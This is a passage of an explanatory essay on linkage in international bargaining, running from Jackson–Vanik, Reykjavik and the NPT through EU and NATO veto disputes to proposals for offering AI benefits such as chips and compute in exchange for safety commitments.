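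Kissinger preferred private pressure, but the Jackson–Vanik amendment became law in January 1975, and within two weeks the Soviet Union cancelled the trade agreement.

| Year | Jews leaving the Soviet Union (approximate) | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 13,000 | Before the amendment |
| 1973 | 35,000 | Congress was debating it |
| 1975 | 13,000 | First year of the law |
| 1979 | 51,000 | The two countries signed SALT II |
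| 1986 | 1,000 | Relations were poor |
| 1989 | 71,000 | Gorbachev's reforms were under way |

The threat may have helped at first, since Moscow stopped collecting the exit tax in 1973. But emigration began to fall in 1974, before the law passed, perhaps partly because the 1973 Arab–Israeli war had made Israel a less attractive destination. The law stayed the same from 1975 to 1989, so it cannot by itself explain why emigration rose to 51,000, fell to 1,000 and rose again. Emigration followed the general state of US–Soviet relations more closely.

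A president cannot quietly drop a link written into law, which makes it hard to dismiss as a bluff but also awkward to bargain with. Soviet officials had given Kissinger private assurances about emigration, but Jackson publicly announced that he expected 60,000 emigrants a year, and Moscow disowned the understanding. Congress had also capped new government credits at $300 million over four years, which reduced the reward for complying. The link applied to Russia until 2012, more than two decades after emigration had opened up.

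### Reykjavik, October 1986

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on ways to shoot down missiles, including from space. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed a package when the two met at Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 October 1986. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, it would halve both sides' strategic (long-range) weapons and eliminate their intermediate-range missiles in Europe. In return, both sides would keep to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty for ten years and confine work on space-based defences to laboratories.

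Experts worked through the night, and by the next afternoon the two leaders were comparing drafts. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records both drafts.

| | Soviet draft | Final American draft |
|---|---|---|
| First five years | Halve strategic weapons | Halve strategic weapons |
| Next five years | Eliminate the rest | Eliminate all ballistic missiles |
| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for ten years | No withdrawal for ten years |
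| Testing space-based defences | Only in laboratories | Whatever the treaty permits |
| After ten years | Negotiate what comes next | Either side may deploy defences |

The disagreement about which weapons to eliminate almost disappeared. Reagan said he would be happy to get rid of all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev replied that they could do that, and Secretary of State George Shultz said, "Let's do it."

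Gorbachev then returned to the word "laboratories". His reason was that defences matter more as arsenals shrink. A system that can stop 500 warheads hardly matters against 10,000, but it would stop an entire arsenal of 500. Reagan answered that nobody needed to fear a defence once the missiles were gone, and that he wanted one in case a "madman" built new missiles. He had promised Americans he would not give up SDI, and he asked Gorbachev to drop the word as a personal favour. Gorbachev said he would have understood a request to buy grain from American farmers, but this was a point of principle. They left a few minutes later.

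The Arms Control Association's *Mikhail Gorbachev (1931–2022)* suggests two possible reasons why Gorbachev held firm: either he believed that SDI threatened the Soviet deterrent, or his colleagues gave him no room to compromise. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* provides some evidence for the second. The Soviet defence ministry had accepted deep concessions on intermediate-range missiles only as part of a package that limited SDI, and that link stopped Reagan from signing.

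### Gorbachev unties the package

In early February 1987 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet General Staff, was still defending the package to a group of visiting Americans that included Kissinger. They told him it made progress impossible. On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to abandon the package. The Politburo agreed the next day, and on 28 February Gorbachev announced that he would accept a separate treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF).

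Yakovlev wrote surprisingly little about SDI in his memorandum, which the National Security Archive (2019) summarizes. He argued that Reagan had less than two years left in office and that the Iran–Contra scandal had weakened him, so only a major new initiative could produce a treaty in time. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, and a bold offer would limit the damage to its image in Europe.

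Savranskaya and Blanton add that Gorbachev had become less afraid of SDI, partly because Soviet scientists doubted that it would work. To see why this mattered, suppose, with invented numbers, that an INF treaty was worth 3 to Moscow and limits on SDI were worth 12. Insisting on both, at the risk of getting neither, makes sense if the chance of getting both is above 20% (3 ÷ 15). If limits on SDI are worth only 3, the chance must be above 50% (3 ÷ 6). After Reykjavik, Gorbachev had little reason to think it was that high.

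Gorbachev went on making concessions after he had untied the package. In April, while Akhromeyev was out of the room, he agreed to include the Oka missile, although it had flown only 400 kilometres in Soviet tests and the treaty's lower limit was to be 500. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". Gorbachev replaced him in May after a West German teenager landed a small plane in central Moscow.

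Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. Under it the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

### A wasted deal or useful pressure

Edward Rowny, an American negotiator, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that only an "artificial" Soviet link to SDI had prevented agreement at Reykjavik. In hindsight, losing that agreement over SDI looks like a large sacrifice. The United States never deployed the space-based shield that Gorbachev wanted to restrain. The two countries did not sign a treaty reducing strategic weapons until July 1991, and it cut them by less than half.

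But part of what the link blocked was never realistic. Most American allies had opposed abolishing nuclear weapons when Gorbachev proposed it in January 1986, and Akhromeyev's American visitors told him that Congress would never have ratified the Reykjavik plan. Treaties halving strategic weapons and limiting intermediate-range missiles were more realistic. The leaders had already agreed to limit intermediate-range missiles to 100 warheads each, with none in Europe, and the link held up that agreement for less than five months.

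American officials credited their own pressure for the Soviet shift. White House staff described SDI as the "lever" that had made Moscow talk seriously about deep cuts. In National Security Decision Directive 260, Reagan called the Soviet package "a major step backward", and when Gorbachev dropped it, he credited allied firmness, in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1987). The treaty's terms partly support him. By refusing to trade SDI, the United States got a treaty that eliminated the last 100 warheads on each side and shorter-range missiles as well. But Yakovlev's reasons for dropping the package had more to do with timing and European opinion than with fear of SDI, so American firmness was probably only part of the explanation.

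The case for the link as a source of Soviet pressure is weaker, since Reagan gave up nothing on SDI in return for it. Congress did more to restrain the programme. In late 1987 it barred tests that went beyond the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty.

Moscow kept its link between defences and strategic weapons for longer, dropping it in September 1989, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty* reported. The same newspaper's *Disagreement Seen on Soviet Concession* reported that the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, insisted his country could still leave a strategic arms treaty if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. Moscow had given up negotiation linkage but kept enforcement linkage, which let the two sides sign a treaty without settling their argument about SDI. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, Russia announced the next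 day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a strategic arms treaty that had never taken effect.

### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 members. It ties together three promises:

- States without nuclear weapons will not acquire them, and will accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
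- All members can have peaceful nuclear technology, and those able to help others with it will do so.
- Members will negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, a duty that falls mainly on the five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967.

In the negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly wanted states without nuclear weapons to promise not to acquire them. Those states, Mexico prominent among them, pressed for two promises in return, access to peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament.

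In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped limit the number, but American security guarantees also gave allies less reason to build a bomb, and in the 1970s the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to stop trying.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must forgo them from the time they join, and inspectors check that they do, but the nuclear powers' promise to pursue disarmament has no deadline. The treaty's first term was 25 years, so in 1995 the states without nuclear weapons could have demanded more before renewing it. They gave up this leverage, the best they had, by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely in return for a list of disarmament principles, stronger reviews and a resolution on ridding the Middle East of weapons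 of mass destruction. They can still leave on three months' notice, but most would be less safe if their neighbours left too.

### When civilian help goes into weapons

Unlike a tariff cut, technical knowledge cannot be withdrawn once another country's engineers have learned it. In the 1950s Canada agreed to give India a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful use. India made plutonium in the reactor and used it in a 1974 nuclear test that it called a peaceful explosion. India had never joined the NPT, and the terms of the aid did not provide for effective inspections.

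The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened their export rules. Many developing countries complained that the group was restricting technology the NPT had promised them. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had never joined the treaty, from its requirement that buyers open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India thus gained access to much of the civilian nuclear trade that was supposed to reward states for joining.

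Researchers disagree about how often civilian nuclear help leads to nuclear weapons. In 2009 the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving more of this help were more likely to start weapons programmes. But a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help, which would produce the same pattern. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes have rarely gone on to build weapons, partly because foreign governments watch them closely and sanctions would hurt them more.

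States can also seek nuclear weapons by routes other than aid. Much of Iran's enrichment technology came from a black-market network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, after which IAEA inspectors found violations.

Suppliers can reduce the risk by providing the benefit without the sensitive technology. Russia supplies fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr under an agreement that the used fuel, which contains plutonium, goes back to Russia. The buyer gets electricity but depends on its supplier, and governments that want their own fuel industry see this as another unequal term. (Offers of AI benefits raise a similar choice between sharing a service and sharing the technology behind it.)

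### The 2026 review conference

The nine nuclear-armed states have roughly 12,000 warheads, down from about 70,000 in 1986. Most of that reduction came from decisions made by the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, as the Cold War ended. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals, expired in February 2026. States without nuclear weapons therefore complain that they have kept their side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty while the nuclear powers have stopped negotiating.

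They had little success at the NPT's review conference in New York that April and May. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five recognized nuclear powers disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the deletions, including references to a successor to New START and to pledges not to use nuclear weapons first.

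The document failed over a separate dispute about Iran. The United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, saw that he lacked consensus and did not put the text forward.

The United States then tried to save part of the package by proposing to adopt the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the proposal, but China objected to taking one part of the draft without the rest, and Russia also refused. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names Iran as a third opponent and describes the Iran conflict as the primary cause of the conference's failure, though it adds that something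 else might have caused a breakdown anyway.

That seems likely, since the two previous conferences had also failed. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement because of a proposed conference on the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. In all three cases a regional dispute stopped members from adopting a text on the whole treaty. The states with the longest-standing complaint, about disarmament, showed more flexibility than the nuclear powers, according to Ireland and five other countries that campaign on the issue.

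The treaty's obligations remain in force without an agreed document. But under the draft, the nuclear powers would also have discussed their national reports in person with other members at the next conference, in 2031. States without nuclear weapons had wanted these discussions as a way to hold the nuclear powers to account, and the provision was lost with the rest of the draft.

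## Recognising and resisting hostage-taking

A state takes a decision hostage when it would accept the decision on its merits but blocks it to gain something else. Iran and the United States were not doing this when they blocked each other's wording at the 2026 review conference, because each objected to the wording itself. A state that would lose from a decision and asks for compensation is bargaining, even if it asks for a lot.

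### Why the two look alike

Suppose a measure needs every member's consent and is worth 20 to all the members but one. That member refuses to consent unless the others grant it a favour that would leave them 8 worse off. It is bargaining if the measure would leave it 5 worse off, but taking a hostage if it would gain 2. Only that member knows whether it would gain or lose, and a hostage-taker has an incentive to claim a loss.

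The others could refuse to pay. A blocker that stands to gain 2 should then give way, while one that would lose 5 will use its veto. If they refuse, the others therefore get 20 when the blocker is bluffing and nothing when its loss is real, whereas paying leaves them with 12 either way. They do better to pay if they think there is more than a 40% chance that the loss is real. Hostage-taking therefore works only if enough objections are honest. If bluffing becomes too common, the others stop paying anyone, and members with real losses veto measures that compensation could have saved.

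Some questions help to tell the two apart:

- Would the blocker accept an exemption? Leaving the measure altogether takes a real loser from −5 to 0, but costs a bluffer the 2 it stood to gain.
- Has it accepted similar decisions before, or this one at an earlier stage?
- Does its demand concern the harm that the decision would do to it?
- Once the others meet the demand, does the objection end, or does a new demand replace it?

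An unrelated demand is, on its own, weak evidence of hostage-taking. Southland's demand for a lower textile tariff had nothing to do with fish, but Southland was still bargaining, because letting Northland fish would have left it worse off by 2.

### One payment and three

Giving up 8 to save a measure worth 20 leaves a gain of 12, but other members will notice that blocking works. If three members each demand a concession of 8, the total of 24 is more than the measure is worth, so it fails even though all three blockers also wanted it. They could each have asked for 6 and received it, but each is tempted to ask for more and hope that the other two ask for less.

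Refusing can be worthwhile if similar measures keep coming up. Members that concede 8 each time gain 36 over three measures. If they refuse and lose the first measure, but this ends the demands, they gain 40 from the other two. However, they have to be able to bear the first loss, which is difficult when the measure is, say, aid to a country at war.

### Trade that never starts

Fear of such demands can stop states from cooperating. In the 1870s Hawaii's sugar planters expanded after a treaty gave them duty-free access to the American market. When the treaty came up for renewal, the United States wanted exclusive use of Pearl Harbor as a naval station, which it obtained in 1887. A government that foresees such a demand may prefer not to build up the trade.

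In *States Held Hostage*, Carnegie (2014) calls this a political hold-up problem and argues that the WTO reduces it by helping to enforce trade commitments. If so, membership should help most where states have the most to fear from each other. Carnegie tested this on about 846,000 observations from 1948 to 2003, each recording one country's imports from another in one year. The analysis controlled for the size of the two economies, the distance between them and other influences on trade.

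Membership raised trade most between politically dissimilar states. One set of estimates in Carnegie's *Supplemental Appendix* implies that imports are higher by the following amounts when both countries are members than when neither is.

| | Similar or allied pairs | Dissimilar or non-allied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Military and economic power | 29% | 45% |
| Alliance | 10% (not clearly above zero) | 41% |
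| Type of regime | 29% | 44% |

Membership also increased investment in fixed capital and trade in goods that depend heavily on contracts, both of which hold-up should discourage. The size of the effect is less certain. In one stricter version of the analysis, membership appears to reduce trade between countries of similar power, although the additional benefit for unequal pairs remains positive. Countries may also join when their relations with old rivals are already improving, which would increase trade anyway. Carnegie cautions that an observational study can't settle whether the theory is right.

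Carnegie (2015), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Coercion*, argues that institutions which solve hold-up problems in trade push coercion into other policy areas. These institutions also do not remove the source of the leverage. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, link that source to one country depending on imports from another more than the other depends on it.

### Hungary and Ukraine

In December 2023 EU leaders faced two decisions on Ukraine that needed the consent of all 27 governments. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, left the room while the other 26 agreed to open membership talks. He then vetoed €50 billion in aid. His stated reasons were that Ukraine was not ready to join and that the aid should not come out of the EU budget. But he also told Hungarian radio that the budget decision was a good opportunity to demand all the EU funds that Brussels was withholding from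 Hungary over the rule of law. The European Commission had released about €10 billion of those funds the day before the summit, saying that Hungary had carried out the required court reforms.

Orbán accepted the EU's aid to Ukraine on 1 February 2024 in return for a yearly debate on it, and got no more of the EU money withheld from Hungary. That suggests he could have accepted the aid all along, which is evidence of hostage-taking. The evidence isn't conclusive, because other governments had been discussing ways to punish Hungary if he kept refusing.

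The membership talks then stalled. They cover 33 chapters grouped into six clusters, and opening a cluster requires unanimity. Brussels Signal (2026) reports that Orbán's government set 11 demands for Kyiv to meet. The EU treats Ukraine and Moldova as a pair, so the veto also stopped Moldova, according to *Moldova's integration with the EU* (2025) by PISM, a Polish research institute. PISM also reports the Hungarian government's explanation that Ukrainian membership would harm the Hungarian and EU economies, and that 95% of participants in a national consultation had opposed it. The economic objection is hard to reconcile with a list of demands, because any harm to Hungary's economy would occur whatever Kyiv conceded to its Hungarian minority.

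Péter Magyar, who defeated Orbán in the April 2026 election, lifted the veto in June after reaching an agreement with Kyiv on minority rights. In Nyheter24's *Minoritetsavtal öppnar för ukrainska EU-samtal* (2026), Magyar says Hungary would consent to opening the first clusters once Ukraine carried out the agreement, but opposes a fast track and would hold a referendum before Ukraine joined. Two clusters had opened by mid-July. In September Hungary vetoed two more, insisting that Ukraine implement the guarantees it had promised, as Euronews' *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process* (2026) reports. Ukraine changed its law on minority education on 12 October, and the next day the Council of the EU's *Enlargement* (2026) announced the opening of both clusters.

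Hungary then held up the last two clusters, 4 and 5. It said it needed more time to study the documents, and Ukraine's envoy said Hungary had made no new demands on minority rights, according to h.ua's *Угорщина заблокувала кластери 4 і 5 у переговорах України з ЄС* (2026). Hungary let the first procedural step go ahead on 20 November, as Euronews' *Hungary to drop veto on opening full EU talks with Ukraine* (2026) had predicted. Formal opening still needs unanimous agreement, and The New Union Post's *The month of truth for historic 2026 of EU accession is here* (2026) says more clusters could open in December.

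Magyar's demands look more like bargaining than Orbán's demand for EU funds does. Protection of minorities has been a condition of EU membership since 1993, so Hungary was raising an issue the other members were supposed to check anyway. Hungary also shifted its position when Ukraine did. The November delay looks less like bargaining, but it is hard to call it hostage-taking without a known demand behind it. Kyiv Post's *The Referendum Trap* (2026) argues that the veto has only moved to the end of the process, where Hungarian voters will hold it.

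### Turkey and the Nordic applicants

Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, and every member had to ratify their entry. Turkey objected that both countries, especially Sweden, sheltered members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which the EU and the United States also class as a terrorist organization. It wanted extraditions and an end to restrictions on arms sales. These demands at least concerned the applicants and the security of an ally, and NATO's secretary general called Turkey's concerns legitimate.

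Both applicants signed a memorandum on the issue in June 2022, and Sweden later tightened its terrorism laws. Turkey ratified Finland's entry in March 2023 but not Sweden's. That July, President Erdoğan said the EU should first reopen Turkey's path to EU membership, and by December he was linking ratification to Turkey's purchase of American F-16 fighter jets. Sweden could deliver neither. Turkey's parliament approved Sweden's entry on 23 January 2024, and three days later the US government notified Congress of a $23 billion sale of jets and upgrades.

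Turkey's early demands could count as bargaining, but the later ones look like hostage-taking because they were unrelated to any harm from Swedish membership and came after Sweden had met much of the original list. Turkey may have gained less than it seems, because the Biden administration already supported selling the jets and the obstacle was Congress.

Hungary's new government narrowed the country's demands to one subject and consented in steps as Ukraine met them, whereas Turkey added new subjects as Sweden made concessions. How demands change in response to concessions is better evidence of motive than the length of the delay, which was about 20 months for Sweden and almost two years for Ukraine's first cluster.

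### A tariff over a trial

A large country can hold another's exports hostage even if it has no veto. In a letter on 9 July 2025, President Trump threatened Brazil with a 50% tariff and demanded an immediate end to the trial of Jair Bolsonaro, the former president accused of plotting a coup. Trump also complained about Brazilian court orders against American social media companies and about a trade deficit he called unsustainable.

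The trade complaint is unfounded, since the United States sells more goods to Brazil than it buys from it. In April the United States had also given Brazil a 10% tariff, the lowest rate in its new scheme, so it was willing to trade on much better terms before it raised the trial. The complaint about social media companies more plausibly reflects an American interest, but it also had little to do with tariffs.

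Most of the tariff increase took effect in August, with exemptions for hundreds of products such as aircraft and orange juice. President Lula refused to intervene, saying that Brazil's courts were independent. In September the supreme court convicted Bolsonaro and sentenced him to 27 years. Two months later the United States dropped the extra tariff on coffee and beef, which had become more expensive for American shoppers. Lula could not lawfully do what the United States demanded, and carrying out the threat hurt the United States as well.

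### Defences and what they cost

Members can take the blocked item out of a package and let the rest go ahead. Finland and Sweden had hoped to join NATO together, but Finland joined eleven months earlier, while Sweden was still blocked. In September 2026 Hungary was willing to let Moldova open a cluster in its EU accession talks without Ukraine, but Euronews reports that other members were reluctant to separate the two. Keeping them together avoided isolating Ukraine but held Moldova back.

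A blocker can extract less when the other members can act without it. If the others in the example could get 15 of their 20 by acting alone, the blocker's consent would add only 5. They would lose by granting any favour that took more than 5 from them, so the demand for 8 would fail. Before Orbán gave way in February 2024, the other EU governments had been preparing to finance Ukraine without Hungary. But acting without the blocker usually costs more or achieves less, and sometimes it is impossible. The other NATO members, for example, could not have admitted Sweden without Turkey's approval.

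Opt-outs suit a member with a real objection to a measure, and refusing one suggests that the member is holding out for something else. In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion and exempted Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from the cost. The following February Hungary held up the loan anyway, demanding that Russian oil flow again through a pipeline across Ukraine. Hungary accused Ukraine of keeping the pipeline shut for political reasons, while Ukraine blamed damage from a Russian attack. Hungary had a real interest in the oil, but it had little to lose from the loan itself because it had no share to pay. Members without any objection may also ask for opt-outs, which would leave fewer to share the cost.

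A deadline helps whichever side is less troubled by what happens if there is no agreement. EU sanctions on Russia lapse unless all members renew them every six months, so every member has a regular chance to hold the renewal hostage. In January 2025 Hungary agreed to a renewal only after the Commission gave assurances about energy supplies. Keeping the sanctions in force until members voted to end them would remove this opportunity, but it would also make it harder to drop sanctions that had stopped working.

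Members can also fall back on a majority vote. In December 2025 EU governments used an emergency economic power, which does not require unanimity, to keep about €210 billion in Russian assets frozen indefinitely. Hungary called this unlawful. Stretching a legal power like this may make other governments wary of granting similar powers in future. Changing the voting rule openly is harder, because the EU treaties require a unanimous decision to switch from unanimity to majority voting.

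Finally, members can answer one link with another. In February 2023, 29 American senators wrote that Congress could not consider selling Turkey the F-16s until Turkey had ratified both Nordic applications. The letter probably helped Sweden join NATO, but it also confirmed that the two issues could be traded for each other. The EU had similar leverage over Hungary through the funds it was withholding. But it was withholding them to protect the independence of Hungarian courts, and releasing any of them in exchange for a vote on Ukraine weakens that purpose. The European Parliament sued the Commission over the €10 billion released in 2023. Counter-links can also escalate, as they have between the United States and China over chips and rare earths.

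### Vetoes as protection

The veto protects states with honest objections, so there is reason to keep it even though abolishing it would be simpler. Suppose a measure brings the other members a gain of 20 and a small state a loss of 5. Under majority voting, it passes and nobody has to compensate the small state. With a veto, the small state can insist on at least 5 in compensation, and the others still gain up to 15. If the measure were worth only 4 to the others, the veto would stop a decision that did more harm than good. Many states would not join a body that could impose such losses on them, and developing countries defend consensus at the WTO for the same reason.

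Even real hostage-taking can have a sympathetic cause. In 2006 Poland blocked the start of EU talks with Russia on a new partnership agreement because Russia had banned Polish meat. Poland had no great objection to the talks, so by the test above this was hostage-taking. But Poland was facing a much larger country alone, and the veto forced the rest of the EU to treat the ban as a common problem. Russia agreed to lift the ban in late 2007, and the talks opened the next year.

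Abolishing vetoes would also restrain weak states more than strong ones. Poland had few ways other than a veto to make its partners act, whereas the United States could threaten Brazil without one.

Under the EU treaties, a majority can take some foreign policy decisions, but a government may stop the vote by citing "vital and stated reasons of national policy". Having to state its reasons publicly makes it more awkward for a government to ask for something unrelated, and others can check whether it still objects once they have dealt with those reasons. The rule doesn't prevent bluffing, since a government can describe almost anything as vital, but it still lets a government with a serious objection block a decision.

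## Offering AI benefits in return for safety commitments

A veto is useful to a country only if others need its consent, and few countries are in that position on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists mainly the United States and China as frontier AI states as of January 2025, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up.

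Other countries can undermine a government's AI safety rules by reselling chips to a developer it has cut off, or by attracting developers with promises not to regulate them. Several proposals would therefore offer these countries computing power, money, training, or access to models or markets if they adopt safety rules and help to stop dangerous systems from spreading. This is participation linkage, with AI as the inducement.

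Many governments want a share of AI's benefits. Participants at a February 2026 summit in New Delhi declared that AI's promise is best realized only when humanity shares its benefits (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Finding governments that want these benefits is easier than designing a trade that both sides would keep.

### What each proposal makes conditional

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a package of three commitments for the United States, its democratic allies and most other states willing to accept the terms. Members would regulate their most advanced AI systems to a common safety standard. The members that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with developing countries. All members would keep high-risk systems, and the hardware for building them, away from non-members. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it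 off from frontier hardware and software.

The package depends on control of chips. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", which would turn existing export controls into a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips.

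Dennis and colleagues describe several kinds of benefits that governments and companies could share, but don't propose a single treaty. The benefits include the resources for building AI (computing power, data, skilled people and know-how), access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. Sharing any of these could be conditional on joining a safety agreement. But two of the three motives they describe for sharing, economic growth in poorer countries and technological independence, involve no such condition. *Sharing the AI Windfall* is more strategic, and suggests that the United States could use benefits to recruit members for a safety coalition or to protect its own lead.

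*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, published in December 2025 by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues at Oxford, makes safety part of the definition of benefit sharing. It combines redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. O'Keefe treats benefits partly as compensation for the burden of regulation, while this framework requires the sharing itself to take place "under conditions of safety".

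A fourth design uses trade. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulation meets international standards, leaving individual companies to their own governments. States would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and a country would have to enforce these restrictions itself to be certified. The reward for joining is market access, as in Nordhaus's climate club.

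*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty", but its conditions concern risk rather than benefits. Developers training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit to audits. If government safety institutes found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make the developer pause, and nobody would receive anything for accepting the pause. Scholefield and colleagues review joint research, benefit sharing and trade restrictions as ways to attract members, but the treaty's listed provisions include none of them. They also say that the treaty would need both the United States and China as members, and neither is likely to join for subsidized computing.

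### Can the giver withhold the benefit?

A benefit gives countries no reason to join an agreement if they would get it anyway. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) defines a public good as something that is available to all and that one user can enjoy without leaving less for others. Published safety research fits this definition, as do open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Much of the safety that an agreement produces is also a public good. If the agreement makes an AI-assisted pandemic less likely, countries that never joined are safer too.

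Computing power is easier to withhold. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Companies can also withhold online services from a country. According to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela in January 2025.

AI companies already sell their models almost everywhere, so Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may be redundant. If Kenya can buy access today, a promise to let it keep buying is worth nothing unless someone might otherwise stop the sales. In that case the proposal is a threat, because it would leave Kenya worse off than it is now if it refused. A real offer has to add something, such as a discount, reserved computing capacity or a model that is not on general sale.

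### Is it worth more than the commitment costs?

Suppose that joining costs a state 4 a year, in audits, lost business and projects it has to give up, and brings benefits worth 10. Joining leaves it 6 ahead, so it joins only if the benefits it could get elsewhere without conditions are worth less than 6.

This assumes that the state has to choose between the two offers, or that they contain much the same things. Suppose a rival gives away models worth 7. If similar models make up 7 of the agreement's 10 in benefits, joining adds only 3, which is less than the 4 the state gives up, so it refuses. If the agreement instead offers chips and training that the rival does not, and members may accept both offers, joining adds the full 10 and the state accepts both.

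The giver can respond to a rival offer of 7 by raising its own benefits above 11 or by reducing the cost of compliance below 3. Raising the benefits is expensive, since the giver has to match what the rival gives away before it gets any safety commitments in return. Reducing the cost of compliance may mean weakening the safety rules. If two rivals both attach conditions, each can win members by attaching slightly milder ones, unless they agree on the same conditions first. The giver's best response may be to offer a benefit that the rival can't provide.

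Some countries would also give up more than others by making the commitment. A government that could never have afforded to train a very large model gives up little by promising not to. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, was worth about $78 million. Many poor states could not afford that, but the Gulf states could. So the countries that would give up the least by joining are mostly those whose restraint matters least for the development of new systems, though they may matter a good deal for smuggling.

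A government signing today can't be sure what the promise will require of it later. Better algorithms let developers build the same model with less computing power, and Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals therefore provide for revising the legal thresholds. Two researchers they cite would revise them as often as every couple of months. As thresholds fall, the rules will cover projects that a country did not consider frontier AI when it joined.

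### Does it help the recipient build what the agreement restrains?

Chips that can run a hospital's diagnostic software can also train AI models. Suppliers of civilian nuclear technology faced a similar dual-use problem, but it is worse for AI because chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium and many more people want them.

O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a recipient leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights. Dennis and colleagues point out another risk, which arises even if nobody cheats. In some models of competition over AI, sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, so a follower that would have stayed out of the race decides it has a chance of winning.

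Providers can reduce both risks by sharing a service but keeping the technology behind it. They could give a country a guaranteed amount of computing capacity for running approved models, or finished tools for forecasting floods and detecting crop disease. Giving money is less safe than it looks, because a government can use it to buy chips if anyone will sell them.

The benefits that are safest to share may be too small to persuade the countries whose restraint matters most. A government with no AI industry might consider subsidized access a fair exchange for accepting safety rules. A government with a serious national programme would be giving up a possible source of military and economic power, and would probably want some of that power in return.

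### Can the giver withdraw it after a breach?

The benefits differ most in how easily a giver can take them back.

| Benefit | Can the giver withhold it? | Could it help to build a forbidden system? | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | No | Yes | No |
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes | Somewhat | Yes, at once |
| Cloud computing | Yes | Yes, unless someone monitors its use | Yes, at once |
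| Chips | Yes | Yes | Only by stopping new deliveries |
| Training for engineers | Yes | Somewhat | No |
| Money | Yes | If it can buy chips | Only future payments |
| Access to markets | Yes | Indirectly, through export income | Yes |

Chips might become easier to withdraw if manufacturers built in mechanisms that blocked forbidden uses. O'Keefe calls this idea speculative and says nobody yet knows how well such mechanisms would resist a well-resourced adversary.

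The earlier condition for enforcement shows how much this matters. Take the state that gives up 4 a year for benefits worth 10, and let δ, the weight its government gives next year, again be 0.5. The state then gains from cheating only if the one-time gain is larger than the yearly loss. If it breaks the rules and nobody notices for a year, it saves 4 but then loses the 6 a year it was gaining from membership. Since 6 is more than 4, it complies.

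Now suppose the state would keep chips and skills worth 3 a year after expulsion. Its loss falls to 3, so it does better by cheating. An unconditional offer worth 3 from a rival has the same effect if the state can take it only after leaving. That offer is too small to stop the state from joining, because 3 is less than 6, but large enough to make it join and then cheat. A giver that checks only whether countries will sign would miss this.

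The giver must also be willing to withdraw the benefits. Cutting off a country's access could shut down services in its schools and clinics, lose the giver's own companies a customer and push the country towards a rival supplier, so the giver may well overlook a minor breach.

### Will the giver keep paying?

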